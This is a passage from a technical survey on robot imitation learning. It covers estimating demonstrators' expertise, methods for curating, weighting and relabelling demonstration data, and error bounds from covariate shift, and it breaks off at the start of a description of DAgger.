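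Suppose two demonstrators supply equal numbers of pairs, with $\alpha = 0.8$ for the first and 0.3 for the second. A good pair comes from the first demonstrator with probability $0.8/(0.8+0.3) = 0.73$, and a bad one with probability $0.2/(0.2+0.7) = 0.22$. A network that learns to predict which demonstrator produced a pair therefore also learns something about the pair's quality.

To convert one into the other, let $x$ be the optimality score of a pair, defined as the probability that the pair would be good if good and bad behaviour were equally common. The probability that the first demonstrator produced it is then

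$$c = \frac{0.8x + 0.2(1-x)}{1.1x + 0.9(1-x)}.$$

A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.5, and a probability of 0.6 to a score of about 0.71. In LEOS-IL, the network outputs $x$, this formula converts it into a prediction of which demonstrator acted, and training corrects the network whenever the prediction is wrong. The method works only if the demonstrators differ in skill. If both had an expertise level of 0.8, $c$ would be 0.5 for every pair and the network could learn nothing about quality.

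The formula requires the expertise levels, so LEOS-IL begins with random values between 0.1 and 0.9. It trains the network for a while, counts the share of each demonstrator's pairs that score above 0.5, takes these shares as the new expertise levels and repeats. Some starting values lead to nearly identical levels for everyone, in which case the method starts again. (If the demonstrators really were equally skilled, this check would reject the correct answer.)

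Pan and colleagues also assume that some recorded pairs are almost certainly good and others almost certainly bad. In the example, $c$ then ranges from 0.22 to 0.73, and we can work out the levels, 0.8 and 0.3, from these two extremes if we know which one corresponds to good pairs. If even the best pairs were only probably good, the range would be narrower and we would get the wrong levels.

Another difficulty is that the score depends on the situation as well as the action. If only weak operators jam the nut, almost all recordings of a jammed nut come from them, so LEOS-IL would tend to give these pairs low scores even where the operator freed the nut perfectly.

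### Swapping good and bad

If we swap the labels "good" and "bad" and replace every $\alpha$ with $1 - \alpha$, only the order of the two terms in the mixture equation changes. In the example, the expertise levels become 0.2 and 0.7. A pair that we used to call good is now called bad, but it still comes from the first demonstrator with probability 0.73. Both labellings predict the same distribution of recordings, so collecting more recordings cannot show which labelling is right.

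The same ambiguity arises with the cats and dogs. Anna and Ben would agree just as often if each were right about 5% of the time and Carl were right 39% of the time. The assumption that people are usually right excluded this possibility. Some imitation methods similarly assume that most recorded actions are good, so they go wrong when good actions are rare.

VILD and ILEED avoid the ambiguity by treating bad behaviour as random, so consistent behaviour in effect counts as good, even when it is wrong. Suppose one driver always rolls past a stop sign and another stops 80% of the time, with equal numbers of recordings from each. On data from this junction alone, ILEED's best fit is that the right policy is always to roll, the first driver is a perfect expert and the second has no skill. The recordings would be less probable if stopping were the right policy, because the first driver's perfect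 consistency would then have to be luck.

LEOS-IL instead has an expert check the predicted labels on a few recorded pairs. If the expert rejects most of them, the method swaps all the good and bad labels. Pan and colleagues used five queries, and in one simulated task a single query worked about as well. But in the worst of their main tests, 14% of the first-round labels were wrong. At that rate, a single randomly chosen query would lead to the wrong decision about one time in seven, and a majority of five about one time in 50.

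These figures assume that the expert can judge a single pair. The nut recordings have 20 steps a second, so the expert would have to judge whether a twentieth of a second of movement was good. Having people rank or annotate whole demonstrations avoids this problem but takes more of their time.

### Refining the scores through practice

LEOS-IL then trains a policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with the reward

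$$r(s,a) = -\ln(1 - x).$$

A score of 0.5 gives a reward of about 0.7, and a score of 0.99 gives 4.6. Even with perfectly accurate scores, maximising this reward need not reproduce the good behaviour, because a policy might collect more reward by staying in a few situations with very high scores. Pan and colleagues prove that the policy matches the good behaviour only under a condition that rules this out.

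The scores are also unreliable in situations that the demonstrators never reached, so LEOS-IL keeps training the scoring network while the policy practises. The network still learns to predict who made each recording, but it also learns to give the policy's actions low scores. It also trains on blends of the policy's pairs and the best recorded pairs, which makes the scores change gradually between the two. After each round, LEOS-IL relabels the highest-scoring recordings as good, always taking the same share of the total.

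As the policy improves, its actions increasingly resemble the good recordings, so marking them down becomes a mistake. LEOS-IL therefore stops relabelling once the set of good recordings has settled. In Ant, a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the average reward fell from 6,085 to 2,130 when Pan and colleagues removed this stopping rule.

### Tests with two levels of skill

Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL only with simulated demonstrators. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning and kept an early, poor version and the final, good one. Each of the six demonstrators was a set of 5,000 pairs drawn from the two versions in different proportions. The share of good pairs ranged across demonstrators from 10% to 90% in one test and from 5% to 15% in the other.

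The rivals included ordinary cloning, ILEED and GAIL, which uses a second network to compare the policy with the demonstrators. There were also two methods designed for imperfect demonstrations, but not VILD. As a reference, Pan and colleagues trained GAIL on the good pairs alone, which would be impossible without labels. The table shows average rewards near the end of training:

| Task | Share of good pairs | ILEED | Best rival without labels | GAIL on good pairs only | LEOS-IL |
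|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10–90% | 1,428 | 1,744 | 5,660 | 6,085 |
| HalfCheetah | 10–90% | 1,526 | 4,336 | 9,278 | 8,751 |
| Swimmer | 10–90% | 17 | 116 | 294 | 305 |
| Walker2d | 10–90% | 440 | 1,187 | 3,703 | 3,959 |
| Ant | 5–15% | 1,377 | 1,473 | 5,542 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 5–15% | 3,768 | 3,976 | 9,194 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 5–15% | 34 | 49 | 244 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 5–15% | 605 | 1,140 | 3,533 | 2,962 |

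LEOS-IL scored at least 1.8 times as much as the best rival without labels in every row. But cloning and ILEED were at a disadvantage because they learned only from recordings, while LEOS-IL also practised in the simulator. Both also got worse if trained too long. At its best point in training, ILEED averaged 345 on Swimmer in the first test and 255 in the second, more than LEOS-IL's averages late in training. On the other three tasks, cloning and ILEED scored far below LEOS-IL even at their best.

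When the demonstrators' skill varied widely, the method estimated their expertise levels almost exactly, and its first round of labels was more than 99.9% accurate. When all the demonstrators were poor, it still ranked them correctly but overestimated their skill. On Walker2d, for example, it estimated levels of 0.18 to 0.29 when the true levels were 0.05 to 0.15, and only 43% of the pairs it first labelled good were actually good. That share rose to 92% after practice and relabelling.

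Some of that improvement came from information that a developer wouldn't have. Pan and colleagues set the share of recordings to relabel as good to the true average, which was 50% in one test and 10% in the other. On Ant with poor demonstrators, setting the share to 15% lowered the reward from 5,932 to 3,663, and setting it to 20% lowered it to 1,757. Setting it to 5% made almost no difference, so a low guess is safer for a developer who doesn't know the true average.

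The demonstrators also matched the method's assumptions unusually well. They behaved in only two ways, which were so different that a network could separate them almost perfectly. Human operators also have habits of grip, speed and timing that identify them but don't indicate their skill. If a network recognises an operator by such a habit, LEOS-IL may wrongly treat the habit as a sign of quality. These tests don't show how often this would happen.

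### When there is no single best policy

All three methods assume there is one best policy and define skill as closeness to it. If demonstrators have different standards, the estimated expertise levels no longer measure skill.

Suppose two drivers behave identically in 90% of their recorded pairs. The other 10% are at stop signs, where one always stops and the other always rolls. The only expertise levels that fit LEOS-IL's model exactly are 1 for one driver and 0 for the other, although they agree about nearly everything. A pair from one side of the dispute gets a score of 1 and a pair from the other side a score of 0. Everything the drivers agree on gets 0.5, because it gives no clue to who was driving. The reward would thus depend mostly on the one disputed habit and hardly at all on ordinary good driving. (The actual procedure might not reach this solution, since scores near 0.5 could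 fall on either side of its threshold.)

The expert's answers then determine which driver has a level of 1. An expert who follows the traffic code would pick the driver who stops, while one who thinks rolling is fine at an empty junction would pick the other. Either way, the expertise level measures agreement with that expert. A developer may want this, but it means the expert has set the standard for everyone's recordings by answering a handful of questions, perhaps without realising it.

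ILEED lets a demonstrator's skill vary by situation, but this does not solve the problem either. It could describe the driver who rolls through stop signs as skilled on the open road and unskilled at stop signs, or it could instead describe the driver who stops in those terms. This might limit the damage, because the disagreement at stop signs would not reduce the weight of either driver's other recordings, but ILEED would still treat one driver's standard as a lack of skill.

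No published test of these methods deliberately includes demonstrators with conflicting aims. The simulated demonstrators all deviate from a single good policy, and the chess players presumably all want to win. The operators in the nut task may have had different standards, but the success score would not measure that difference. A developer who suspects a conflict could sort the recordings by intention, as Sagheb and Losey suggest, and then estimate skill within each group, but would still have to choose which group the policy should follow.

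## Selecting, weighting and re-recording demonstrations

Any operator can record both good and bad demonstrations, so an estimate of each person's skill is not enough to judge a particular recording. Developers can instead curate individual recordings before training by removing some, giving others more weight or asking people to record new ones. Even very large collections may need curation. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of the robot model OpenVLA greatly reduced the training weight of DROID, a collection of 76,000 robot demonstrations from 13 institutions, because it hurt performance.

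A developer can judge a recording by its own properties, by its effect on a trained policy or by asking someone to watch it. Each method applies a standard, sometimes one that nobody chose deliberately.

### Length and smoothness

The simplest rule keeps the shortest recordings, assuming that quick demonstrations are skilled. In the nut recordings, this would mostly pick out the experienced operators. It can fail when all the recordings are good. In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 720 high-quality demonstrations of six tasks on a two-armed robot and trained one policy for all six. The policy succeeded in 60.0% of 150 attempts when trained on all the recordings. When trained on only the shortest two-thirds, it succeeded in 47.3%, no better than when trained on a random two-thirds (50.0%).

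Smoothness, meaning small changes in action from one step to the next, has a similar problem. A jerky recording may show a beginner struggling with the controls, but the task also needs abrupt changes, such as closing a gripper. In simulation, Xu and colleagues also tried keeping the recordings with the largest changes, which did not work well either.

### Predictable recordings

Recordings are easier to copy when similar situations come with similar actions, as the comparison of the two planners suggested. DemInf, the method of Hejna and colleagues, measures this by the mutual information between situations $S$ and actions $A$:

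$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S).$$

$H(A)$, the entropy of the actions, measures how hard it is to guess an action without knowing the situation, and $H(A \mid S)$ measures how hard it is when the situation is known. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

Suppose half the recorded steps are on the open road and half are at stop signs, and the only actions are driving on and braking. If the driver always drives on when the road is open and always brakes at signs, the mutual information between situation and action is 1 bit. If the driver brakes at only half the signs, it falls to 0.31 bits. A driver who never brakes is perfectly predictable but scores 0, because $H(A)$ is also 0. Without the $H(A)$ term, a recording with the same action at every step could get the best possible score.

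A low $H(A \mid S)$ should help for several reasons. A network can fit a simple distribution more closely, and a distribution with one peak has no separate peaks for the policy to average or mix up. Predictable actions also limit the harm from information the policy lacks. If an operator can see an object that is hidden from the camera, her movements will look partly random to the policy, and $H(A \mid S)$ is at least as large as the information the hidden object gives about her actions.

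However, predictable behavior can still be bad. A driver who brakes on the open road and drives through every stop sign also scores 1 bit.

In effect, DemInf scores a recording by comparing how common its actions are in similar situations with how common they are overall. The score therefore depends on the other recordings, not on whether the actions are correct. Suppose drivers steer left and right equally often overall, but 80% pass a certain box on the right. Passing on the right then contributes $\log_2(0.8/0.5) = 0.68$ bits and passing on the left $\log_2(0.2/0.5) = -1.32$, although both are fine. A minority can also score higher. If only 20% of drivers brake at the stop signs in the earlier example and nobody brakes elsewhere, braking at a sign scores 1 bit because braking is so rare overall, while rolling through scores −0.17.

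To estimate these frequencies, DemInf compresses observations and short stretches of action into short lists of numbers and looks at each observation-action pair's nearest neighbours. It then averages the scores over each recording and removes the lowest-scoring recordings whole. Removing single low-scoring steps would risk cutting out the grasp. In the experienced operators' nut recordings, the score is high while the gripper moves freely and lowest around the grasp, because it is hard to predict exactly when the gripper will close.

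Hejna and colleagues trained plain image-based behavior cloning policies on filtered robomimic recordings and tested each setting 600 times. On the can task, filtering raised success by more than 10% over using all the data. On the nut task, DemInf was the only method they tried that did better than training on all the data.

The results on real robots were less uniform. An operator recorded 60 demonstrations of putting a pen in a cup, half of them with deliberate mistakes such as dropping the pen or moving jerkily. A policy trained on the half that DemInf scored highest did far better than one trained on a random half, but training on all 60 did slightly better still. Each policy was tested 15 times, so that small difference could be due to chance. Even so, the flawed recordings apparently still had some value, perhaps because they helped the network learn to interpret the camera images.

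Pauses are the clearest example of how a high mutual information score can be misleading. A robot that stands still for a long time is very predictable in that position, so a recording with long pauses can score well. Hejna and colleagues recommend removing pauses before scoring and checking that every recording completes the task. Both steps add criteria that mutual information does not supply.

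### Tracing a policy back to its recordings

A more direct way to value a recording is to remove it, retrain the policy and see what changes. With thousands of recordings this is far too expensive, so researchers estimate the change with an influence function:

$$\Psi(z) = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\, G^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z).$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $\ell(z)$ is its loss, $\theta$ is the policy's parameters and $f$ is whatever the developer wants to improve. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell(z)$ determines the direction in which $z$ shifts the parameters. $G$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss, and its inverse accounts for how tightly the rest of the data constrain the parameters. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ converts the resulting shift into a change in $f$. If $\Psi(z)$ is positive, giving $z$ more weight should raise $f$.

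Suppose nine drivers steer straight ahead, recorded as 0, and one steers at 1. A policy that minimises squared error outputs 0.1. Without retraining, the formula estimates that dropping the recording with value 1 would change the output by −0.09, while the actual change is −0.1.

The estimate is accurate for small changes to the data, but curation often removes a third or half of it. Adding up the separate scores also ignores how recordings depend on each other. If only two recordings show how to free a jammed nut, each may seem dispensable because the other remains, and a developer who removes both leaves no example of the skill in the data.

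### Credit for success and blame for failure

The formula needs an $f$ that reflects the task, and a low cloning loss does not guarantee success. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, use the average outcome of the policy's own test runs. They train a policy on all the data, run it several times and mark each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. The influence of demonstration $\xi$ is then

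$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\; \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right],$$

where $\tau$ is a test run, $R(\tau)$ is its mark, $T$ is the number of steps and $\Psi_a$ estimates how much the demonstrated pair $(s,a)$ raised the probability of the action $a'$ that the policy took in situation $s'$. A demonstration earns credit for encouraging what the policy did in successful runs and blame for encouraging what it did in failed ones.

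For example, suppose a policy succeeds in six runs and fails in four. If a demonstration's summed influence is 2 in each success and 4 in each failure, its score is proportional to $(6 \times 2 - 4 \times 4)/10 = -0.4$, so it counts as harmful although it also contributed to the successes. Each run is labeled a success or failure as a whole, so when the policy grasps the nut perfectly and then drops it, the failure also lowers the score of a demonstration that shows a perfect grasp. Such errors average out with enough runs.

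The method can also rank new recordings before a developer adds them to the training set. Agia and colleagues report that diffusion policies reached state-of-the-art results when trained on less than 33% of the robomimic data, selected with this method, and that they saw similar gains on real robots. They also found that choosing data by simple measures of quality sometimes yielded worse data than choosing at random.

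CUPID scores recordings by the success measure, so in the nut task it doesn't mark a recording down when the nut knocks against the peg, and may mark it up for being quick. The scores also depend on what happens in the test runs. If the nut never jams in those runs, there is little to raise the score of a recording that shows how to free it. A developer who keeps only the top-ranked recordings may then delete that one, and discover the problem only when a nut jams in use.

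### Ten good examples as the standard

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, judge recordings by whether they help the policy predict a small reference set of good demonstrations. They leave out the matrix $G$ and scale every gradient to length 1, which gives the score

$$\max_{(s',a') \in V} \; g(s',a')^{\top} g(s,a).$$

$V$ is the reference set, and $g(s,a)$ is the direction in which training on a pair moves the policy's parameters. A recorded pair scores 1 if its direction matches that of some reference pair, and −1 if even the closest match has the opposite direction. The method averages these scores over each recording and keeps the recordings with the highest averages.

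Taking the maximum over the reference set, rather than the average, protects styles that are rare in it. Suppose the set contains nine passes on the right of a box and one on the left, and the two sides pull in opposite directions. A recording that passes on the left would score $(1 - 9)/10 = -0.8$ with the average but 1 with the maximum. If the set contained no left pass, the recording would score −1 even with the maximum. One example is therefore enough to protect a style, but whoever chooses the references must think to include it.

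Lee and colleagues tested the method on a robomimic set of can recordings, half of which are deliberate throws. With 10 successful recordings as references, 99.4% of the steps the method kept came from correct placements. The resulting policy succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method. When the task was grasping a banana with a real robot, the success rates were 86.7% for the method and 56.7% for the best competing method.

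These tests were easier than real use would be, because the method kept exactly as many recordings as there were successes, a number the researchers knew. Someone who knows that number can usually delete the failures directly. A further test is more interesting because none of its recordings were failures. The 80 recordings showed a robot moving a peach, a mango, a snack and a packet of gum, and the references showed a banana. The policy trained on the best-scoring half moved the banana in 93.3% of attempts, more often than one trained on all 80. In this test, the references defined which movements were relevant rather than which operator was competent.

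When Lee and colleagues selected single steps instead of whole recordings, their method kept too many grasping moments and dropped reaching movements and alternative ways of succeeding. DemInf would have dropped the grasps. However, a method that selects only whole recordings cannot use just the good part of a flawed one, such as a beginner's attempt that goes wrong only at the end.

If the ten reference drivers all make full stops at stop signs, recordings of rolling stops will tend to score low, and the reverse happens if they all roll through. The choice of ten recordings can therefore settle a conflict of standards for the whole collection. Unlike averaging, this method at least settles it through a choice that someone can inspect.

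### Fifty tasks and billions of parameters

Influence functions become slow to compute for large models because each recorded step has a gradient with one entry per parameter. CUPID's policies had about 24 million parameters, whereas π0, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions, has 3.3 billion. Xu and colleagues estimate that scoring 560,500 recorded steps from 50 tasks with the standard approach would take about 8,055 hours on one graphics processor. Their method, ATHENA, takes 25.7 hours.

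Most of the saving comes from the structure of neural networks. In a linear layer, the gradient for one step is the product of two much shorter lists, the layer's inputs and the errors passed back to it. ATHENA compresses the two lists before multiplying them, so it never stores the full gradient. It also replaces $G$ with an approximation that keeps only its largest components. The speed-up somewhat overstates ATHENA's advantage, because the standard approach ran out of memory unless it processed one step at a time.

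Ranking the recordings of all tasks together can remove most of one task's recordings when the scores for different tasks are not on the same scale. When Xu and colleagues kept the top two-thirds of their 720 real-robot recordings by overall influence, they kept 115 of the 120 recordings of picking fruit but only 13 of the 120 of stacking bowls. ATHENA therefore ranks each recording twice, by its effect on its own task and by its effect on the others, converts each rank to a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the two. A recording with 0.9 for its own task and 0.5 for the others scores 0.45. Selecting by this combined score gave a balanced set of recordings across tasks.

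In simulation, Xu and colleagues removed different shares of 2,500 recordings and retrained π0. They also trained a newer model, π0.5, on the recordings selected for π0. The table gives average success over the 50 tasks, in scenes like those in the recordings and in randomly altered ones:

| Share of recordings removed | π0, familiar scenes | π0, altered scenes | π0.5, familiar scenes | π0.5, altered scenes |
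|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 15.4% | 57.0% | 25.7% |
| 10% | 44.7% | 17.7% | 67.3% | 37.8% |
| 25% | 42.0% | 14.8% | 64.2% | 37.2% |
| 50% | 43.4% | 17.3% | 63.3% | 34.2% |
| 75% | 35.4% | 12.4% | 53.9% | 26.7% |
| 90% | 23.9% | 9.7% | 37.9% | 16.8% |

π0 performed about as well when trained on half the recordings as on all of them. The small gains from removing recordings are harder to trust, because removing a quarter gave worse results than removing half, and removing recordings at random also helped in some cases.

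Four tasks account for about 60% of π0.5's ten-point improvement in familiar scenes. In one of them, pressing a bell, the model trained on all the demonstrations succeeded in 6% of tests in familiar scenes and 85% in altered ones, which should be harder. Something other than bad recordings probably caused the low score in familiar scenes. The π0.5 results also include no comparison with removing demonstrations at random.

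On the real robot, the policy trained on the two-thirds of the recordings that ATHENA selected succeeded in 102 of 150 attempts (68.0%), compared with 90 of 150 (60.0%) for the policy trained on all the recordings. Chance could produce a gap of this size. Chance is much less likely to explain the advantage over the policy trained on the shortest two-thirds, which succeeded in 47.3% of attempts.

Filtering seems to help mainly when there is plenty of data. When Xu and colleagues used only five or ten of the simulated tasks and removed half the recordings, every selection method did worse than training on everything. They had little to gain from selection in a pool of 150 uniform recordings of three tasks, but with a mixed pool of 1,650, removing half raised success in familiar scenes from 36.3% to 48.3%. In Guo and colleagues' nut experiments, removing the inexperienced pair's recordings from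 a small mixed set would also have made the policy worse.

### When the minority matters

Two of the real-robot tasks are relevant to the concern that filtering deletes rare but valuable recordings. In one, the robot had to move a box under a shelf. Half the recordings had a dark tablecloth, stray objects and no obstacle, and the operator dragged the box. A third had a light tablecloth, no stray objects and an obstacle, and the operator lifted the box over. Only the remaining sixth had both stray objects and an obstacle, and the operator again lifted the box. A policy trained on all the recordings tended to rely on the scene's appearance and dragged the box into the obstacle.

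ATHENA's selection gave the informative sixth of the demonstrations a larger share of the data, and success rose from 52% to 74%. A score based on outcomes can therefore keep a useful minority of demonstrations in the data, at least when leaving them out causes failures in the test runs.

In about a third of the bowl-stacking recordings the left arm moved first, and in the rest the right arm did. Both orders work, but the trained policy sometimes sent the two arms towards different bowls at once and got stuck. Selecting demonstrations raised success from 56% to 68%. If it did so by removing most of one group, little was lost, because either order is fine. Removing most of the smaller group would be more troubling if it were the drivers who stop at stop signs, and the success rate would not reveal the problem.

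### Asking people about a few recordings

A developer can also ask people to judge some of the recordings and then extend those judgements to the rest. *Learning to Discern* (2023) uses quality labels for a small batch of demonstrations to train a network that scores other recordings, including those of new demonstrators. Hejna and colleagues object that the method still needs labels and that its representation of recordings does not account for how easy the actions are to learn.

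Labels are often comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two recordings is better than to rate either one. The usual model is again noisy rationality, applied to judges instead of drivers. Each recording has a score, and the log odds that a judge prefers one recording to another equal the difference between their scores. If the scores differ by 2, judges prefer the higher-scoring recording in 88% of comparisons. If half the judges prefer the driver who stops and half the one who rolls, the two recordings get equal scores, even though every judge prefers one of them.

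*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning* (2021) weights recordings instead of discarding them. Each recorded pair has a confidence weight $w$, which multiplies its loss. Suppose 70 passes at a junction are full stops and 30 are rolling stops. If each full stop has weight 1 and each rolling stop 0.1, the rolling stops make up 3 of the 73 units of weight, or about 4%. The method learns the weights together with the policy. It trains on the weighted data, compares the result with a small amount of human evaluation, such as a ranking of a few demonstrations, and adjusts the weights to improve agreement.

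Weighting demonstrations is less drastic than deleting them, because a rare recovery with a low weight still has some effect on a policy that has no other example of it. But the judges' ranking determines which recordings count as better, even among those the judges never saw.

### Good movements with the wrong instruction

Some recordings are bad only because they are mislabeled. Many recent policies take a written instruction as well as camera images, and a recording of someone picking up a bottle may be labeled with the instruction to put it in a box. A filter that checks only movements will keep this recording because the movement is fine, but the policy will learn the wrong meaning of the instruction from it.

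*Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases by comparing each recording with similar ones. It estimates the task separately from each camera and from the record of the robot's movements. Each estimate combines the labels of the 30 most similar recordings with the distance to the average recording of each task. The audit then multiplies the estimates together, giving less weight to uncertain ones. For example, if the head camera's view is blocked and its estimate is split equally between picking and placing, that estimate gets no weight. If the wrist camera's estimate gives picking a probability of 90%, it gets a weight of 0.53, and the combined estimate for picking is 76%. An instruction to place the bottle would then count as a mismatch.

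Holk and colleagues gave 30% of the recordings in two real-robot collections a wrong instruction. Among the mismatches it detected, the audit proposed the right replacement in 94.9% of cases in one collection and 97.9% in the other. They then trained policies on the first collection, which contains 1,260 recordings of simple actions with a mug and a piece of paper:

| Treatment of suspected mismatches | Success on all actions (80 attempts) | Success in placing (20 attempts) |
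|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 73.8% | 50% |
| Removed | 78.8% | 40% |
| Relabelled | 90.0% | 65% |

Removing the suspect demonstrations helped overall but may have hurt placing, the action that needs the finest control. Relabelling kept the movements and corrected their labels. The figures for placing are based on 8 to 13 successes each, so they are only suggestive.

In simulation, removing mismatches raised the success rate from 58.7% to 77.5% in one group of tasks, made almost no difference in another, and slightly lowered the average in a third, from 86.2% to 83.2%. The success rate did not capture most of the benefit in the third group, because a policy could infer the task from the arrangement of the scene and succeed while ignoring the instruction. When Holk and colleagues kept the scene but asked for a different object, the policy trained on uncleaned data grasped the requested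 object in 28.3% of attempts and the one it associated with the scene in 40.3%. After cleaning, the figures were 41.4% and 14.3%.

The audit depends on most labels being right. If all but one annotator called picking "placing", it would accept their labels and flag the one annotator who used the words correctly. It also needs a fixed list of tasks with several recordings of each, so it does not yet work for free-form descriptions.

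### Guiding people while they record

A developer who can still reach the demonstrators may be able to prevent inconsistent demonstrations instead of correcting for them later. Gandhi and colleagues, who described operators unknowingly reaching for a nut by different routes, compare each new demonstration with a policy trained on the existing ones. They train several copies of that policy and measure how much the copies' actions differ. A large difference means the situation is new to the policy, so the method accepts whatever the person does there. Where the copies' actions are similar, the method accepts the demonstration only if its actions are close to the policy's.

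Suppose the gripper moves across the table and then down in all the existing recordings. If a newcomer moves it down and then across, the method treats the demonstration as incompatible because the action is unfamiliar in a familiar situation. It does not treat a demonstration of freeing a jammed nut as incompatible if nobody has recorded that situation before. This exception for new situations protects rare recoveries, whereas a score based only on predictability does not.

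In a user study, Gandhi and colleagues had new people add demonstrations to an existing set, with and without guidance towards compatible behaviour. The study covered two simulated tasks and one in which a real robot arm put food on a plate. Policies retrained with the guided demonstrations succeeded more often on all three tasks. Unlike filtering, guidance does not discard demonstrations that people have already spent time recording. Most people can also easily change their route to a nut once they know that it matters.

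The measure is less dependable as a filter for finished recordings. Hejna and colleagues used it this way, and it did well on recordings with deliberate mistakes, whose erratic actions were easy to spot. On recordings of members of the public picking sweets out of bins with a two-armed robot, this measure and the other methods compared with DemInf often did only slightly better than random selection.

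Guidance also gives whoever records first a lasting influence on the data. If the first drivers roll through stop signs, the method will prompt a newcomer who stops to drive more like them, because the junction is familiar and stopping differs from the policy's prediction. This is harmless when drivers differ only in their choice of route, but when their standards differ, the newcomer may be the only person who could have shown that something was wrong, and the finished collection would not record the disagreement.

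## Situations that the experts never demonstrated

Curation only selects from existing recordings, so it cannot add situations that the experts never demonstrated. Such situations matter even if they are rare, because a policy's own small errors can lead it into them. Researchers use the term covariate shift for the difference between the situations in the training data and those that the policy brings about.

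Take a car in a lane. Let $x_t$ be its distance from the middle at step $t$ and $a_t$ the sideways movement that the driver chooses, so that

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t.$$

A driver who corrects half of any deviation $x$ from the middle follows the rule $a = -0.5x$, where $a$ is the change in position at each step. If this driver starts in the middle and stays there, every recorded pair is $x = 0$, $a = 0$. The rule $a = 0.05x$ also fits these recordings with zero loss, but it steers away from the middle. It increases any deviation by 5% at each step, so a car that the wind pushes 1 centimetre off the middle is about 1.3 metres off after 100 steps.

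### Error that grows with the square of the task's length

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bounds on this effect. Let a task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the expert visits. For behaviour cloning,

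$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert.

Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation that the expert visits. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most the error rate at that step, $\epsilon_t$. In the worst case, the policy never recovers and every remaining step has a loss of 1, which adds at most $T$ to the total loss. Summing $\epsilon_t T$ over all steps gives $T^2\epsilon$.

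With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$, which is also the highest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is pessimistic, though. A policy that errs independently with a probability of 1% at each step and can never recover spends about 37 of the 100 steps off course on average. In a 10-step task, it spends about 0.5 steps off course, so making the task ten times as long multiplies the number of steps off course by about 70.

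The outlook is better when mistakes are recoverable. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a policy has error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations that it brings about itself, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

The proof starts with an attempt that the expert controls throughout, then gives the policy control of one more step at a time, starting with the first. Each extra step adds at most $u$ to the expected cost, and only if the policy disagrees with the expert at that step. With an error rate of $\epsilon$, the total added over $T$ steps is at most $uT\epsilon$. If the expert needs three steps to get back on course, $u$ is about 3, and a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most about 3 to the cost. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as high as 100, and the bound is 100 again.

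Behaviour cloning reduces the error rate in situations the expert encountered. The second bound requires a low error rate in situations the policy itself encounters, and recordings of the expert alone are not enough to measure that rate.

### When the length penalty disappears

The calculation for a fixed error rate per step is correct, but it may be too gloomy about what a given number of demonstrations can achieve. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, look at the share of attempts in which the policy departs from the expert at any point. If that share is 5%, the policy loses at most 5% of the reward available in an attempt, however long the attempt is. They prove that cloning with the log-likelihood loss loses at most

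$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $R$ is the most reward that an attempt can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training chooses among, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. If an attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the number of steps drops out altogether. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$, and the loss grows with the length of the task but no longer with its square.

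This holds only if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the policy can represent the expert exactly, and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Robot policies nearly always use the same parameters throughout, but demonstrators who vary or disagree violate the first condition. The error then shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If there are rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

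In Foster and colleagues' tests on simulated walking and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the cloned policy worse. The experts were neural networks with the same architecture as the policies, so the second condition held by design, but it may not hold for a human expert. In another test, the policy had to close brackets in the right order. Longer sequences required a more complex expert, and the error grew with length.

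Continuous actions create a further difficulty. If any departure from the expert counts as a mistake, then steering at 0.301 when the expert steered at 0.300 is a mistake, and practically every attempt contains one. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the expert is perfectly consistent and disturbances to the machine die out on their own. Their proof uses two machines that the recordings do not distinguish well enough. The corrections that steady one destabilise the other, so a policy that imitates the expert closely risks making small errors grow.

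The result covers every method that learns only from the recordings and produces a smooth policy with one action per situation. It need not apply to diffusion policies or policies that predict chunks of actions. In a simulation of a system designed to be difficult, a diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. (All the learned policies eventually did worse than no control, because the system was stable on its own.) Chunks and diffusion may therefore help even with a single demonstrator who works in one way. However, the proof concerns the worst case and does not establish how often robot tasks resemble it.

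### How DAgger collects the missing examples

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), adds the policy's own situations to the training data. It works in rounds:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
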